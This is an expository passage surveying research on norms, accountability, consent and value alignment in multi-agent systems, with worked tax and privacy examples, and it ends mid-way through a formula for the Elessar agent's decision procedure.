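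One reason to leave a breach possible is that nobody can foresee every situation. Singh imagines a researcher whose agreement forbids her to publish joint results on her own. When a severe algae bloom develops unseen beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay, she tells the press without asking her collaborators. The project absolves her because she was protecting public health. Software that enforced the agreement by blocking the disclosure would have left the public at risk.

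Breaches can also reveal that a norm is bad. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) warns that institutions moving activities online are tempted to replace norms with hard constraints, because constraining people is easier there. It argues that this can violate people's rights and make society less safe. If Gimli blocked every public post, its designers would have fewer chances to learn that some were justified, though they could still learn something from users' complaints.

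Singh and his colleagues make a more basic argument about autonomy. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous when it can perform complex tasks without supervision. Chopra and Singh instead treat autonomy as a social relation that includes the ability to do something unexpected in violation of a norm. They add that innovation requires a willingness to deviate. On this view, an agent that cannot post publicly does not respect Harold's prohibition, because it has no decision to make. Murukannaiah and colleagues therefore infer from the autonomy of principals that any norm may be violated.

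This explains how a norm differs from a barrier, but it doesn't show that a designer should never build barriers. A bank clerk who can't open the vault alone still makes many decisions that the bank can hold her accountable for. The designer has to weigh how bad and how permanent a breach would be against how often someone would have a good reason to commit one.

Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement's terms automatically, largely prevent the parties from breaking the agreement. Singh and Chopra, in *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications*, argue that this rigidity limits their practical use. They propose contracts that state what each party owes but that the parties can still break.

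Designers can also combine the two approaches. In Chopra and Singh's driverless-car system, the manufacturer commits to installing a device that safely disables a car after an hour of driving without certification, but the owner can override it by declaring an emergency. Gimli could likewise block public posts while Harold is present unless Frank declares an emergency, such as Harold going missing in the crowd. Harold would need to be able to question that declaration afterwards, because otherwise Frank could declare an emergency whenever he wanted to post publicly.

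### Who can demand an explanation

In *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh defines accountability as the power of one principal to call another to account for its actions. This power comes from the norms between them. Harold can therefore ask Frank why their location appeared in public. Neither norm requires Frank to answer a stranger who reads the post.

Computer scientists have often treated accountability as traceability, meaning a reliable record of who did what. Chopra and Singh argue that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for losing private records even if nobody can trace the attacker who took them. If Alice gets Bob to break a norm for her, she remains accountable, even though a perfect log of the system may show only Bob's action. A log could also show that Gimli posted at 3.04 but not why Frank had allowed it to.

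Other researchers have modelled accountability as the penalty for failing to do what others expect. Chopra and Singh object that this changes the norm. If Don, the nurse, will lose his bonus for giving a controlled drug without a prescription, he in effect faces a different rule: get a prescription or give up the bonus. Under that rule, once he gives up the bonus, he has nothing left to explain. Even if he knows that nobody will punish him for giving the drug to a patient whose heart has stopped, he is still accountable for giving it.

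Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect outside the laboratory in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When day-care centres in Israel started fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. One explanation is that parents began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. If Frank faced a small charge for revealing Harold's location, he might treat revealing it in the same way.

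Someone can also be accountable without being to blame. In an example from Chopra and Singh, a mortgage lender's algorithm uses no racial criterion but rejects creditworthy Black applicants. The regulator calls the lender to account, but clears it after finding that it broke no lending norm, did not foresee the result and was not negligent. The regulator can then tighten the norm and require lenders to monitor their results and report them quarterly.

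That might help later applicants, but not those the lender has rejected. In Singh's notation, the violation of one norm can be the condition of another, so a designer can add a commitment to compensate anyone harmed by a breach. Here the lender broke no norm, so that commitment would never take effect. It would help these applicants only if its condition were the discriminatory result itself.

In the mortgage example, the regulator questions the lender, not the algorithm. Singh places accountability with the person or organisation that uses the software. This makes handing a task to Gimli different from handing it to a friend. If Frank asks a friend to keep Grace informed, he can delegate the commitment. In Singh's model, his own commitment is then suspended and can resume if the friend fails. Gimli isn't a principal and can't take over the commitment, so Frank remains bound by it throughout.

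But Frank may not know why Gimli failed. Chopra and Singh find it unsatisfactory for a company to sell an autonomous vehicle and then escape accountability for accidents because the vehicle was autonomous. A designer could therefore add a norm under which Gimli's maker commits to Frank that the software will notice when a companion has objected to public sharing. Harold would ask Frank for an explanation, and Frank could ask the maker, who could use a log to find out what Gimli had detected. This arrangement establishes who owes whom an explanation, but not who would have to pay damages in court.

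### Consent

Harold's prohibition protects him only until he agrees to a post. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) compares two accounts of consent. In one, consent is an inner choice, such as Harold deciding that he doesn't mind. This doesn't explain how a decision he told nobody about could give Frank permission. In the other, consent is a communicative act that changes what Frank may do. This account has trouble with mistakes, such as Harold pressing "yes" when he meant "no".

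Singh draws on the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who separates doing wrong from being culpable. Frank wrongs Harold if his post harms Harold and Harold never agreed to it, even if Frank sincerely believed he had permission. Frank is culpable if he posts without believing that Harold has agreed, even if Harold secretly has.

To reconcile the two accounts, Singh adapts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people judge a communication by whether it is true, whether the speaker has the appropriate beliefs and intentions, and whether it is justified in its social setting. Singh derives nine criteria for valid consent from these three standards. The last column below applies them to Gimli.

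| Criterion | What it requires | What Gimli could check |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Harold communicates his consent | Whether he replied to a request |
| Free will | Nobody coerces him | Whether he could refuse without penalty |
| Truth | His relevant beliefs are true and complete | Whether the request named the audience and what they would see |
| Capacity | He is mentally fit to decide | Only warning signs |
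| Cognition | He understands and intends what he is agreeing to | Whether he confirms it when asked again |
| Attention | He gives the decision proper thought | Very little, beyond an implausibly quick reply |
| Statutes | He meets legal conditions, such as a minimum age | His age and the rules that apply |
| Power | Frank does not dominate him | Whether he depends on Frank, for example as an employee |
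| Honesty | Frank does not mislead him | Whether the post matches the request |

Harold's smile into Frank's camera is visible, but that isn't enough, because he may think the photograph is for a family album. The "I agree" button has a similar weakness. Singh traces it to a doctrine called notice and choice, under which a company discloses what it will do with people's information and asks them to accept. People can rarely work out how a company might combine and pass on their information, and they usually can't negotiate the terms, so a click establishes little beyond the fact that it was visible.

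An agent also should not infer a broad grant of consent from a narrow one. If Harold lets Frank share one photograph with Frank's friends, he has given Frank an authorisation. If he lets Frank decide who may see and repost his pictures, he has given Frank a power to grant permissions to other people. In *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2025), Singh follows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld in calling Harold's side of such an arrangement a liability, meaning that someone else can change his legal or social position.

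Singh's 2022 criteria cover giving consent but not withdrawing it. His earlier work on norms can represent withdrawal because it lets the party who bears the burden of a norm cancel that norm. Harold bears the burden of the authorisation he gave Frank, so he can cancel it. Gimli must then stop relying on it.

Cancelling the authorisation doesn't take down a photograph that is already online. Frank had permission when he posted it, so he hasn't violated any norm. If Harold should be able to have it removed, the designer needs a second norm, under which Frank commits to deleting the photograph within an hour of Harold withdrawing consent. Similarly, European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but doing so doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful.

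Withdrawing permission can also harm people who rely on it. Owners in the ocean project may withdraw an instrument from the shared pool only when nobody is using it, which protects experiments in progress. A similar delay would make little sense for Harold, since strangers could find him while he waited.

Before relying on consent, Gimli has to establish that Harold or someone entitled to speak for him gave it, that it covers this audience and content, that he hasn't withdrawn it, and that nothing suggests it was invalid. If Gimli can't establish all of this, it should ask again or share only with Grace. But if it asked every time, Harold would soon start pressing "yes" without reading. Singh recognises this problem and calls for ways to get explicit consent without being tedious, but he doesn't supply one.

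### Whether formal norms lose human judgement

Human norms work partly because people know when to ignore them. Grace may choose not to notice that Frank's message is ten minutes late, and a shopkeeper may let a regular customer pay next week. Karen Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, objects to smart contracts on these grounds, because people use contracts to manage their relationships and automatic enforcement can get in the way. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, observed that there was no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, so designers who wrote norms down were simplifying something researchers had not fully explained.

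Defenders can reply that writing a norm down doesn't require anyone to apply it mechanically. Laws are formal, yet courts excuse people who break them for good reasons. Singh and Singh's *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* takes such reasons from court cases because the stakes are real and lawyers contest every claim. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The boat was destroyed and the family were injured. The Vermont Supreme Court held in 1908 that necessity could justify using the dock. In *Tarasoff*, a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that the duty of confidentiality did not excuse the failure to warn her.

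Singh and Singh turn such reasoning into argument schemes, patterns of argument that an agent can use and others can challenge. In one scheme, an agent argues that it should break a norm because it ought to protect its client's interest and breaking the norm would do so. The conclusion stands only if the answer is yes to three questions based on Habermas's standards: do the facts support it, does the agent sincerely believe it, and is it justified in the social context?

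They test this on a volunteer who helps poor borrowers complete loan applications and has to report their income truthfully. If she overstates a client's income so that he can buy an expensive house, she may mean well but leave him with payments he can't afford, so her reason fails the first question. If she overstates it to offset a bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh think her reason may pass all three. That is debatable, because he might still be unable to afford the loan, and a false application could get them both into trouble. People can use the questions to work out what to argue about, but they still have to judge the answers themselves.

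Singh and Singh's account of one legal case shows how easily a summary can lose detail. They cite the case of a Colorado baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding as an example of personal values failing to justify breaking an anti-discrimination law. But the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018 because the state commission had shown hostility to his religion, and it left the wider question open. Singh and Singh also acknowledge that their theories and cases come from Western democracies, and that a personal interest might be a weaker excuse in a more collectivist culture.

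Slavkovik and colleagues want institutions to respond to the reason for breaking a norm as well as to the breach itself. In their examples, a driverless taxi that speeds to save time gets a fine, but one that speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care does not. A car that speeds because its owner wants to show he can afford the fines also gets a fine, and the institution ignores that breach when considering whether to change the rule. When activists openly break a social network's ban on nudity to argue that the ban obstructs breast-cancer education, the network sanctions them but records the protest as a sign that the rule may need to change.

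This would preserve much of the judgement that automatic penalties remove. However, the institution often has to learn the motive from the party that broke the norm, so a show-off who knows the categories can claim to be protesting. Slavkovik and colleagues have not built or tested the system. They argue that a toy version would have taught them no more about the design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. But a trial with real users could show how often people successfully misrepresent their motives.

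The objection is therefore stronger against automatic enforcement than against formal norms. Even so, a formal deadline changes Frank and Grace's relationship, because Gimli would record every late message as a violation, even when Grace would have preferred not to notice. She can release Frank from the commitment or not ask for an explanation, provided the designer hasn't attached an automatic penalty. But the record remains, and someone less forgiving could use it later.

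Judgement also takes time. Singh wanted norms that computers could process because the ocean project expected thousands of participants, too many to settle their differences by telephone. There would also be too many for people to hear every explanation in person. Singh and Singh suggest referring difficult cases to people, or training software on past interactions to answer the critical questions. The software would be faster, but it would take over the judgements that critics fear will be lost when norms are formalised.

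## Choosing a set of norms and testing it

People who want more equal incomes could back a flat tax, a steeper one or stricter inspections, but each might harm something else they care about. A designer therefore has to compare the effects of different norms, then check that the chosen set still works when people don't behave as expected.

### How well a norm serves a value

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) judges a norm by its consequences. It describes the world as states linked by actions, and a norm changes which state an action leads to. On payday, for example, a worker's savings grow by the whole salary with no tax, and by 80% of it with a 20% tax. A path is a sequence of moves from one state to the next.

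For each value, a person's preference between the states before and after a step is a number from −1 to 1, which is positive if the later state serves the value better. The norm's alignment with the value is the average of these numbers over every step of every path that the norm allows:

alignment = Σₚ Σ_d Pref(before, after) / Σₚ length(p),

where p runs over the paths and d over the steps of each path. There are usually too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues take a random sample of paths of a fixed length. They give every step equal weight for simplicity, although they point out that some paths are likelier than others in reality and could count for more.

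Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 60. A norm takes 30% of each income and shares the proceeds equally, which leaves them with 16, 23 and 51. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is the sum of the differences between all pairs of people, counting each pair twice, divided by 2n² times the mean income, where n is the number of people. The norm reduces it from 200/540 to 140/540. Equality, defined here as one minus the Gini coefficient, therefore rises from 0.630 to 0.741. Because there is only one path, with one step, the norm's alignment with equality is this increase, 0.111.

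Applying the same tax again to what people now hold raises equality by 0.078, to 0.819. The average gain per step falls to 0.094 even though equality is still rising, so a designer should compare norms over the same number of steps.

When the preference is simply the change in some measure, the intermediate states cancel out, so only the first state, the last state and the number of steps affect the result. A norm that ruined someone for years before restoring their income would score the same as one that reached the same end smoothly. Sierra and colleagues suggest that a designer could also consider how much the preferences fluctuate along the way.

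### A second value and a change of weights

Suppose the three people also value keeping what they earn, and the designer measures this by the lowest share of their original income that anyone ends up with. Before the tax, this measure is 1. Afterwards, the poorest person has 160% of their original income, the middle person 115% and the richest 85%, so the measure falls to 0.85.

One value has gained 0.111 and the other has lost 0.15. Whether this is an overall improvement depends on the weight given to each value, which comes from whatever method the group used to combine its members' value systems.

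| Norm | Incomes | Equality | Lowest share kept | Score, equal weights | Score, 0.6 on equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 20, 60 | 0.630 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% tax | 16, 23, 51 | 0.741 | 0.85 | −0.019 | +0.007 |
| 100% tax | 30, 30, 30 | 1.000 | 0.50 | −0.065 | +0.022 |

With equal weights, the 30% tax scores about −0.02, so the designer rejects it. If the weight on equality rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the designer accepts it. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.574, and few surveys could measure a group's values precisely enough to show whether the group's weight on equality is above or below that threshold.

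The last row of the table shows a worse problem. Both measures change in direct proportion to the tax rate, so the best rate is always one of the extremes. A program searching for the best rate would return 0% below a weight of 0.574 and 100% above it, so a tiny change in the weights could move the recommendation from one extreme to the other.

One remedy is to aim for enough of a value instead of as much as possible. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes setting a satisfactory level for each value. If everyone must keep at least 80% of their income, the highest permissible rate is 40%, which raises equality to 0.778. The group would still have to agree on the 80%, but people can probably discuss that more easily than a weight of 0.574.

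*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) instead optimises several values at once without combining them first. Such methods typically discard any option that another option beats on one value and at least equals on the rest. This can remove many bad norms, but it would remove none here because every increase in the tax rate improves equality but reduces the lowest share kept, so someone would still have to choose a rate.

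### Searching for better norms

A designer can work out the consequences of one tax rate for three people by hand. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, automated the search for norms in a larger case. Their simulated society has 200 people, who each start with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. At each step, the simulation ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, and members of each group pay a set share of their wealth into a common fund. The fund grows by 5%, and each group then receives a set share of it. Ten people always try to avoid paying, and any who are caught pay the tax and a fine.

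The society has four norms: the tax rates, how the fund is shared, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. Twelve numbers specify all four. The chance of catching an evader cannot exceed 50%, because enforcement is difficult.

Montes and Sierra consider two values, equality and fairness. They score equality as 1 minus twice the Gini coefficient, so it runs from −1 to 1. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, and it scores 1 if all ten evaders finish in the poorest group and −1 if none do. Montes and Sierra score the final state of each path, while Sierra and colleagues score the average change. The two methods rank norms identically when the preference is the change in a measure and all paths have the same length and start from the same range of states.

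The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 random sets of norms and simulates each one 500 times for ten steps. It then repeatedly picks two sets at random, keeps the one with the higher average score, and blends the numbers of two such winners to make new sets. The five best sets survive unchanged into the next generation. The search ends when a set scores above 0.9 or further generations stop improving the scores, so the resulting norms are very good but not necessarily the best possible.

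The table gives the results of four searches. The third maximised the product of the two scores, and the fourth maximised whichever score was lower.

| | Equality only | Fairness only | Product of both | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
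| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The norms chosen for equality reduced the Gini coefficient from about 0.33 to 0.025, but they also let most evaders become the richest people in the society. The norms chosen for fairness put about 96% of evaders in the poorest group, partly by taxing the richest groups, where uncaught evaders end up, and giving the money to those in the middle.

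Montes and Sierra present these results to illustrate a method, not as tax policy. Nobody in their model works less, moves away or starts evading because of a 79% tax. Montes and Sierra also expect the best norms to change with the kinds of people in the society, so norms chosen for ten people who always evade may be poor ones for 200 people who evade when they expect to gain from it.

### What each norm contributes

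A designer who has found a good set of norms may want to know which of them make it effective. Testing this by removing one norm at a time can mislead, because norms often depend on each other. For example, a fine is useless if nobody catches evaders.

Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the participants. Suppose that catching evaders without fining them would raise a fairness score by 0.1, that a fine without detection would add nothing, and that the two together would add 0.5. If the designer introduces detection first, detection adds 0.1 and the fine adds 0.4. If the fine comes first, it adds nothing and detection adds 0.5. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.3 for detection and 0.2 for the fine.

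The calculation requires a baseline to represent a missing norm. Montes and Sierra chose one that leaves everyone's wealth unchanged, with no tax, no detection, no fine, and a fund that would distribute any money equally.

| Norm | Credit in the equality set | Credit in the fairness set | Credit in the product set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Sharing of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
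| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The tax rates get nearly all the credit for equality, but Montes and Sierra are probably wrong to infer that wealth evens out as soon as the society collects the tax. The rates in this set are fairly similar for all five groups, and a tax that takes the same proportion from everyone leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged until the society distributes the money. The sharing norm gets so little credit because the baseline already shares the fund equally, so its score of 0.03 measures the benefit of departing slightly from equal shares rather than the benefit of sharing itself.

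The zero for tax rates in the product set could mean that the tax rates never matter, or that they help in some combinations of norms and do harm in others. Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm could lower the score in the product set and one other set, though not in the equality set, so the zero doesn't show that the designer can drop the tax rates.

They also measure the compatibility of the values under a set of norms, defined as the lowest score any value receives. Under the equality norms, compatibility is −0.28. The fourth search maximized compatibility and reached 0.74 on both values. Maximizing compatibility is maximin applied to values instead of people, so it protects the worst-served value but not necessarily the worst-off person. The product search had only slightly lower compatibility, at 0.71, and a much higher fairness score.

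### Choosing norms from a ranking

A tax rate can be set as a number, but many norms are rules that a designer either adopts or doesn't. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) starts with a list of candidate norms, a ranking of values, and a yes-or-no judgement of whether each norm promotes each value.

Their example is an airport border. One candidate norm lets everyone cross freely, which promotes free movement. The other six promote safety. Three of them require an identity card, a passport and a security check respectively, and the other three require a customs form from everybody, only foreigners or only locals. Some of these norms cannot be combined, because free crossing excludes all the others, a passport and an identity card serve the same purpose, and the general customs form makes the two narrower versions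 redundant.

The method first ranks the norms. A norm that promotes the top value ranks above one that doesn't, and lower values are used only to break ties. It then ranks sets of norms. A set with more of the highest-ranked norms ranks higher, and lower-ranked norms are used only to break ties. The designer adopts the highest-ranking set that has no conflicts or redundancies. If free movement is the top value, that set contains only free crossing. If safety is the top value, it contains one document check, the security check and one version of the customs form.

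Serramia and colleagues designed this method partly to correct an earlier one of theirs, which turned the ranking into numbers and added them up. This made the result depend on how many norms had been written for each value. Suppose free movement is worth 3 points and safety 2. Free crossing scores 3, but three safety norms together score 6 and win, even though the group ranked free movement first.

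The ranking method avoids this by never letting a lower value outweigh a higher one. That is a strong commitment too, since one norm that helped free movement slightly would be chosen over any number of norms that prevented serious accidents. The method also ignores how much a norm helps. A 30% tax and a 100% tax both promote equality, so the method would give a group that put equality first no reason to prefer one over the other. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) extends the method to norms that promote or damage values to different degrees, and lets a decision-maker describe those degrees with labels instead of numbers.

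Sets of norms that tie in the ranking can still differ in ways that matter. When safety is the top value, a customs form for foreigners only ties with a form for everyone, because each counts as one norm that promotes safety. Many people would object to the first as discriminatory, but the ranking does not reflect this because equal treatment is not on the list of values. A designer should therefore look at all the tied sets before picking one.

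Montes and Sierra calculate a norm's effect on a value from a simulation, while Serramia and colleagues ask the decision-maker. The decision-maker may be wrong about what a norm will do, and a simulation may leave out something important. For a choice between a few familiar rules, an experienced border official's judgement is probably better than a crude simulation. Setting twelve interacting tax parameters requires a simulation, because nobody could guess their combined effect.

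### Proving what a specification guarantees

A high average score can hide an occasional disaster, so designers can use formal verification to look for one. The designer builds a mathematical model of the specification, including the roles, the permitted actions, the norms and the consequences of breaking them. A program called a model checker then explores every state the model can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. If it doesn't, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. *Desen*, by Kafali, Ajmeri and Singh, includes norms between people in this process alongside the software's controls.

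Murukannaiah and colleagues list four kinds of property to check. Liveness means something good happens, and safety means nothing bad happens. Robustness is how long something good lasts, and resilience is how quickly the system recovers from something bad. The table applies them to the 30% tax, first if everyone pays and then if the richest person may hide their income and still collect a share.

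| Property | If everyone pays | If the richest person may hide their income |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness: equality eventually reaches 0.9 | Holds after four rounds | Fails if they always hide it |
| Safety: equality never falls below its starting level of 0.630 | Always holds | Fails in the first round |
| Robustness: how long equality stays above 0.630 | Indefinitely | After one honest round, through three rounds of hiding but not a fourth |
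| Resilience: how quickly equality recovers after a first round of hiding | No recovery needed | One honest round raises it to 0.725 |

If everyone pays the tax, the safety property has a short proof. The tax reduces the gap between any two people's incomes by 30% and leaves total income unchanged, so the Gini coefficient falls by 30% each round. This is true for any set of incomes, including ones the designer never tried.

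In the counterexample, the richest person hides their 60, so the tax raises only 9 from the other two, and each of the three receives 3. They end up with 10, 17 and 63. Equality falls to 0.607, lower than it would be without the tax, because the middle person has lost 3 and the richest has gained 3.

Since people can break any norm, a designer learns most by first assuming that everyone complies, then dropping that assumption for one norm at a time. The properties that then fail show which breaches matter most and where to spend money on inspections. Some model checkers can handle probabilities. Suppose inspectors make the richest person pay the ordinary tax with probability p. Expected equality after one round is 0.607 + 0.133p, which is above the starting level if p is greater than 1/6.

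The proof doesn't establish that inspectors will manage one in six. It also covers only the breaches in the model, so a designer who thought of hidden income but not of bribed inspectors would get a correct proof about a system that differs from the real one. Adding a norm against bribery would help only if people kept that norm or somebody enforced it. Because people are autonomous, a designer can prove only that a property holds if particular people comply, or if they break the rules no more often than a stated rate.

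### Simulating the people who will live under it

A designer can use simulation to study how often people might comply. The designer gives each simulated person an income and a rule for making decisions, runs the specification many times, and records what happens. The designer can then test the same tax on a society of honest people, opportunists, or any mixture of the two.

In the tax example, the richest person ends up with 51 by paying and 63 by hiding their income. If inspectors catch half of those who hide, an opportunist who cares only about the expected amount will pay once the fine exceeds 12. Raising the fine changes how many people evade in a simulation with such opportunists, but it can't in Montes and Sierra's model, where the same ten people always evade and nobody else does. A simulation could also let people copy neighbours who have evaded successfully, so that evasion spreads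 from a single uncaught evader.

*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes a simulation study of aporophobia, the philosopher Adela Cortina's word for rejection of the poor. Experts classified real kinds of policy by whether they discriminated against poor people, and the discriminatory ones led to greater inequality in the simulation. The finding depends on how the researchers modelled poor people's opportunities, but those assumptions are explicit enough for a critic to change them and run the simulation again.

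Murukannaiah and colleagues would let stakeholders guide the simulation. They suggest generating dilemmas for each user from their past interactions and known value preferences, including cases where two norms conflict or where one user's preferences conflict with another's. Harold might not object to a clause about "companions" when he reads it, but he would probably object after watching a simulated Gimli publish his location.

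Simulation can miss rare failures that a model checker would find. If the richest person is honest in the first round and then hides their income 10% of the time, independently in each round, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they hide it in all of the next four rounds, which brings equality below its starting level. A designer who simulated those four rounds 500 times would have about a 5% chance of seeing this happen. But a model checker has to cover every possible state, which becomes impractical as the number of people grows. Designers can use it on a small version of the system and simulate the large one.

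The simulated people in the test should also differ from those in the search. A set of norms that was chosen because it suited ten particular evaders will look good if it is tested on the same ten.

### When the formula misses the value

Neither proofs nor simulations test whether the formula for each value captures what people meant. If it doesn't, a designer can prove that a system is safe even though its stakeholders wouldn't want it.

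The three-person example shows how the Gini coefficient can fail, even though it is a respectable measure. Suppose that, instead of taxing everyone, a norm takes 15 from the richest person and gives it all to the middle one. The incomes become 10, 35 and 45. Equality is again 0.741, as it was under the tax, although the poorest person has gained nothing. Someone who supported equality because they wanted to help the poor would see a large difference between two norms that score the same.

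Sierra and colleagues show that changing the formula used to represent a value can reverse a ranking of norms. In their experiment, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 9. They compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, using four formulas for how a player might understand equality. When one player always cooperated and the other chose at random, the formula that measured only the gap between the players' gains ranked the graduated tax first. The formula that measured only the cooperative player's own gain ranked it last, and the two intermediate formulas rated all three norms equally.

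The complete reversal is less alarming than it looks, because few people would call the own-gain formula a version of equality. But even under the strictest formula, the norm that promoted equality best, the graduated tax, did so partly by making people poorer. Nobody receives the tax money in this experiment, so two cooperating players each keep 3 instead of 6.

An automated search makes this problem worse because it looks for any norms that raise the score, including ones the designer would have ruled out if they had thought of them. In Montes and Sierra's fairness set, the poorest fifth of the population pays almost no tax but receives only 2% of the common fund, which keeps any evaders in that group poor. But the group has 40 members and the whole society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the people kept poor are not evaders. This set of norms can still score 0.93 because the fairness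 formula includes only evaders.

A formula at least makes the mistake visible. Anyone can read Montes and Sierra's definition of fairness and see what it leaves out, whereas a minister who promises a fair tax system can mean almost anything. Designers also need some kind of score to compare thousands of sets of norms. But Montes and Sierra leave it to the system's designer to decide what each value means, and a designer can easily overlook what a formula omits.

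Stakeholders can help before the search begins. The designer can show them pairs of outcomes without the scores and ask which serves the value better. For example, the distributions 16, 23, 51 and 10, 35, 45 have the same Gini coefficient. If most people say the first is more equal, the coefficient isn't measuring what they mean by equality. Osman describes a more ambitious version with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. Doctors read patient cases and mark whether an action promoted, damaged or did not affect each of four values: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. An algorithm will then search for the formulas that best fit their answers. The study was still under way when Osman wrote. Patients might well give different answers from doctors about autonomy.

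A formula that matches people's judgements in nearly every ordinary case can still fail on the norms the search selects, because those norms tend to produce unusual situations. The designer should therefore show stakeholders the selected norms and describe what happens to particular people under them. An honest person in the poorest group of Montes and Sierra's society could object to receiving 2% of the fund without understanding the Gini coefficient. The designer could then add a term for how honest poor people fare, run the search again and show stakeholders the new result.

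This can take several rounds, and it is reasonable to stop when newly optimised norms no longer provoke new kinds of complaint. If groups keep disagreeing about what a value means, the designer should test the norms under each group's formula and report the results separately. A set that does well under all the formulas is safer than one that is excellent under only one. This holds at least until the system is running and its membership or people's values change, as Ajmeri and colleagues expect.

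## How an agent chooses when norms and values conflict

Even if designers choose norms carefully, an agent will sometimes be unable to follow all of them, or will hurt someone by following them. It then has to choose what to do, often within seconds and without asking anyone.

### What the agent has to represent

Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2017), in *Arnor*, worked out what such an agent needs to know. In their example, an agent on Alice's phone decides whether to ring aloud when a friend calls while she is meeting with two coworkers. The agent has to represent Alice's goals, such as being reachable and working without interruption, and the goals of the other people its actions affect. It needs plans for reaching those goals (ring, vibrate or stay silent) and a description of the context, including where Alice is, who is nearby and their relationship to her. It also needs to know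 which norms apply and what sanctions people use to enforce them, such as a scowl from a coworker.

Arnor is a method that guides developers through these steps. In a six-week trial, 30 graduate students each built a ringer agent, some with Arnor and some with an earlier method that covers goals and context but not norms. Those using Arnor spent an average of 13.3 hours, compared with 17.7 hours for the others, but the quality of their designs did not differ significantly. In simulated meetings, the two groups' agents complied with norms about equally often. The Arnor agents drew fewer sanctions in three of four scenarios and slightly more in the fourth, where coworkers gradually stopped minding the noise. Since everyone built the same application, the trial is weak evidence about other kinds of agent.

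The agents in *Elessar* also represent values. A user model holds people's goals and value preferences, a social model holds norms and sanctions, and a world model holds contexts and available actions. Gimli counts Frank and anyone accompanying him as stakeholders in a decision. Grace is at home when Frank meets Harold, so Gimli considers her interests only through Frank's commitment to her.

An agent with these models can recognise three kinds of conflict. One is between norms. Alice is obliged to answer her callers and to keep her phone from disturbing her coworkers, so if Bob calls during the meeting, a loud ring would meet her obligation to him but break the one to Charlie and Dave. With Arnor, the developer ranks the norms for each context, so that silence takes priority in a meeting. A fixed ranking would fail if Bob were calling after a car accident. Bob's agent could then tell Alice's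 agent that the call is urgent, and her agent could let the phone ring and tell her coworkers why.

A norm can also conflict with the values of the agent's own user. Suppose Frank visits a drug rehabilitation centre. His promise to Grace still applies, but he may care more about privacy there than about anything the promise protects.

Finally, one person's values can conflict with another's, as Frank's wish for recognition conflicts with Harold's wish for privacy in Times Square. Ranking the norms would not resolve this conflict or the one at the rehabilitation centre, because both involve values as well as norms. Elessar handles all three kinds of conflict by assigning numbers to everything at stake.

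### Elessar's procedure

Ajmeri and colleagues adapted VIKOR, Serafim Opricović's method for choosing between options when criteria conflict. In Elessar, each value of each person is a separate criterion, so Frank's privacy and Harold's privacy count separately.

The agent gives every option a utility f for each person's values, based on how well the option complies with the norms and what sanctions would follow. Each value also has a weight w, which is higher if the value matters more to that person. No norm can rule out an option on its own. Breaking a promise lowers some of the utilities, but the agent will still break it if the other utilities and weights are high enough. This comes close to treating a breach as acceptable as long as the agent accepts the sanction, which Chopra and Singh object to.

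For each value, the agent then finds the highest utility any option offers, f\*, and the lowest, f⁻. An option's loss on that value is

loss = w (f\* − f) / (f\* − f⁻).

The loss is 0 for the option that serves the value best and w for the option that serves it worst. If all the options serve the value equally well, every loss is 0.

Two numbers summarise each option. S is the sum of its losses over every value of every person, and R is its largest single loss. The agent combines them as

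Q = k (S − S\*) / (S⁻ − S\*) + (1 − k) (R − R\*) / (R⁻ − R\*),

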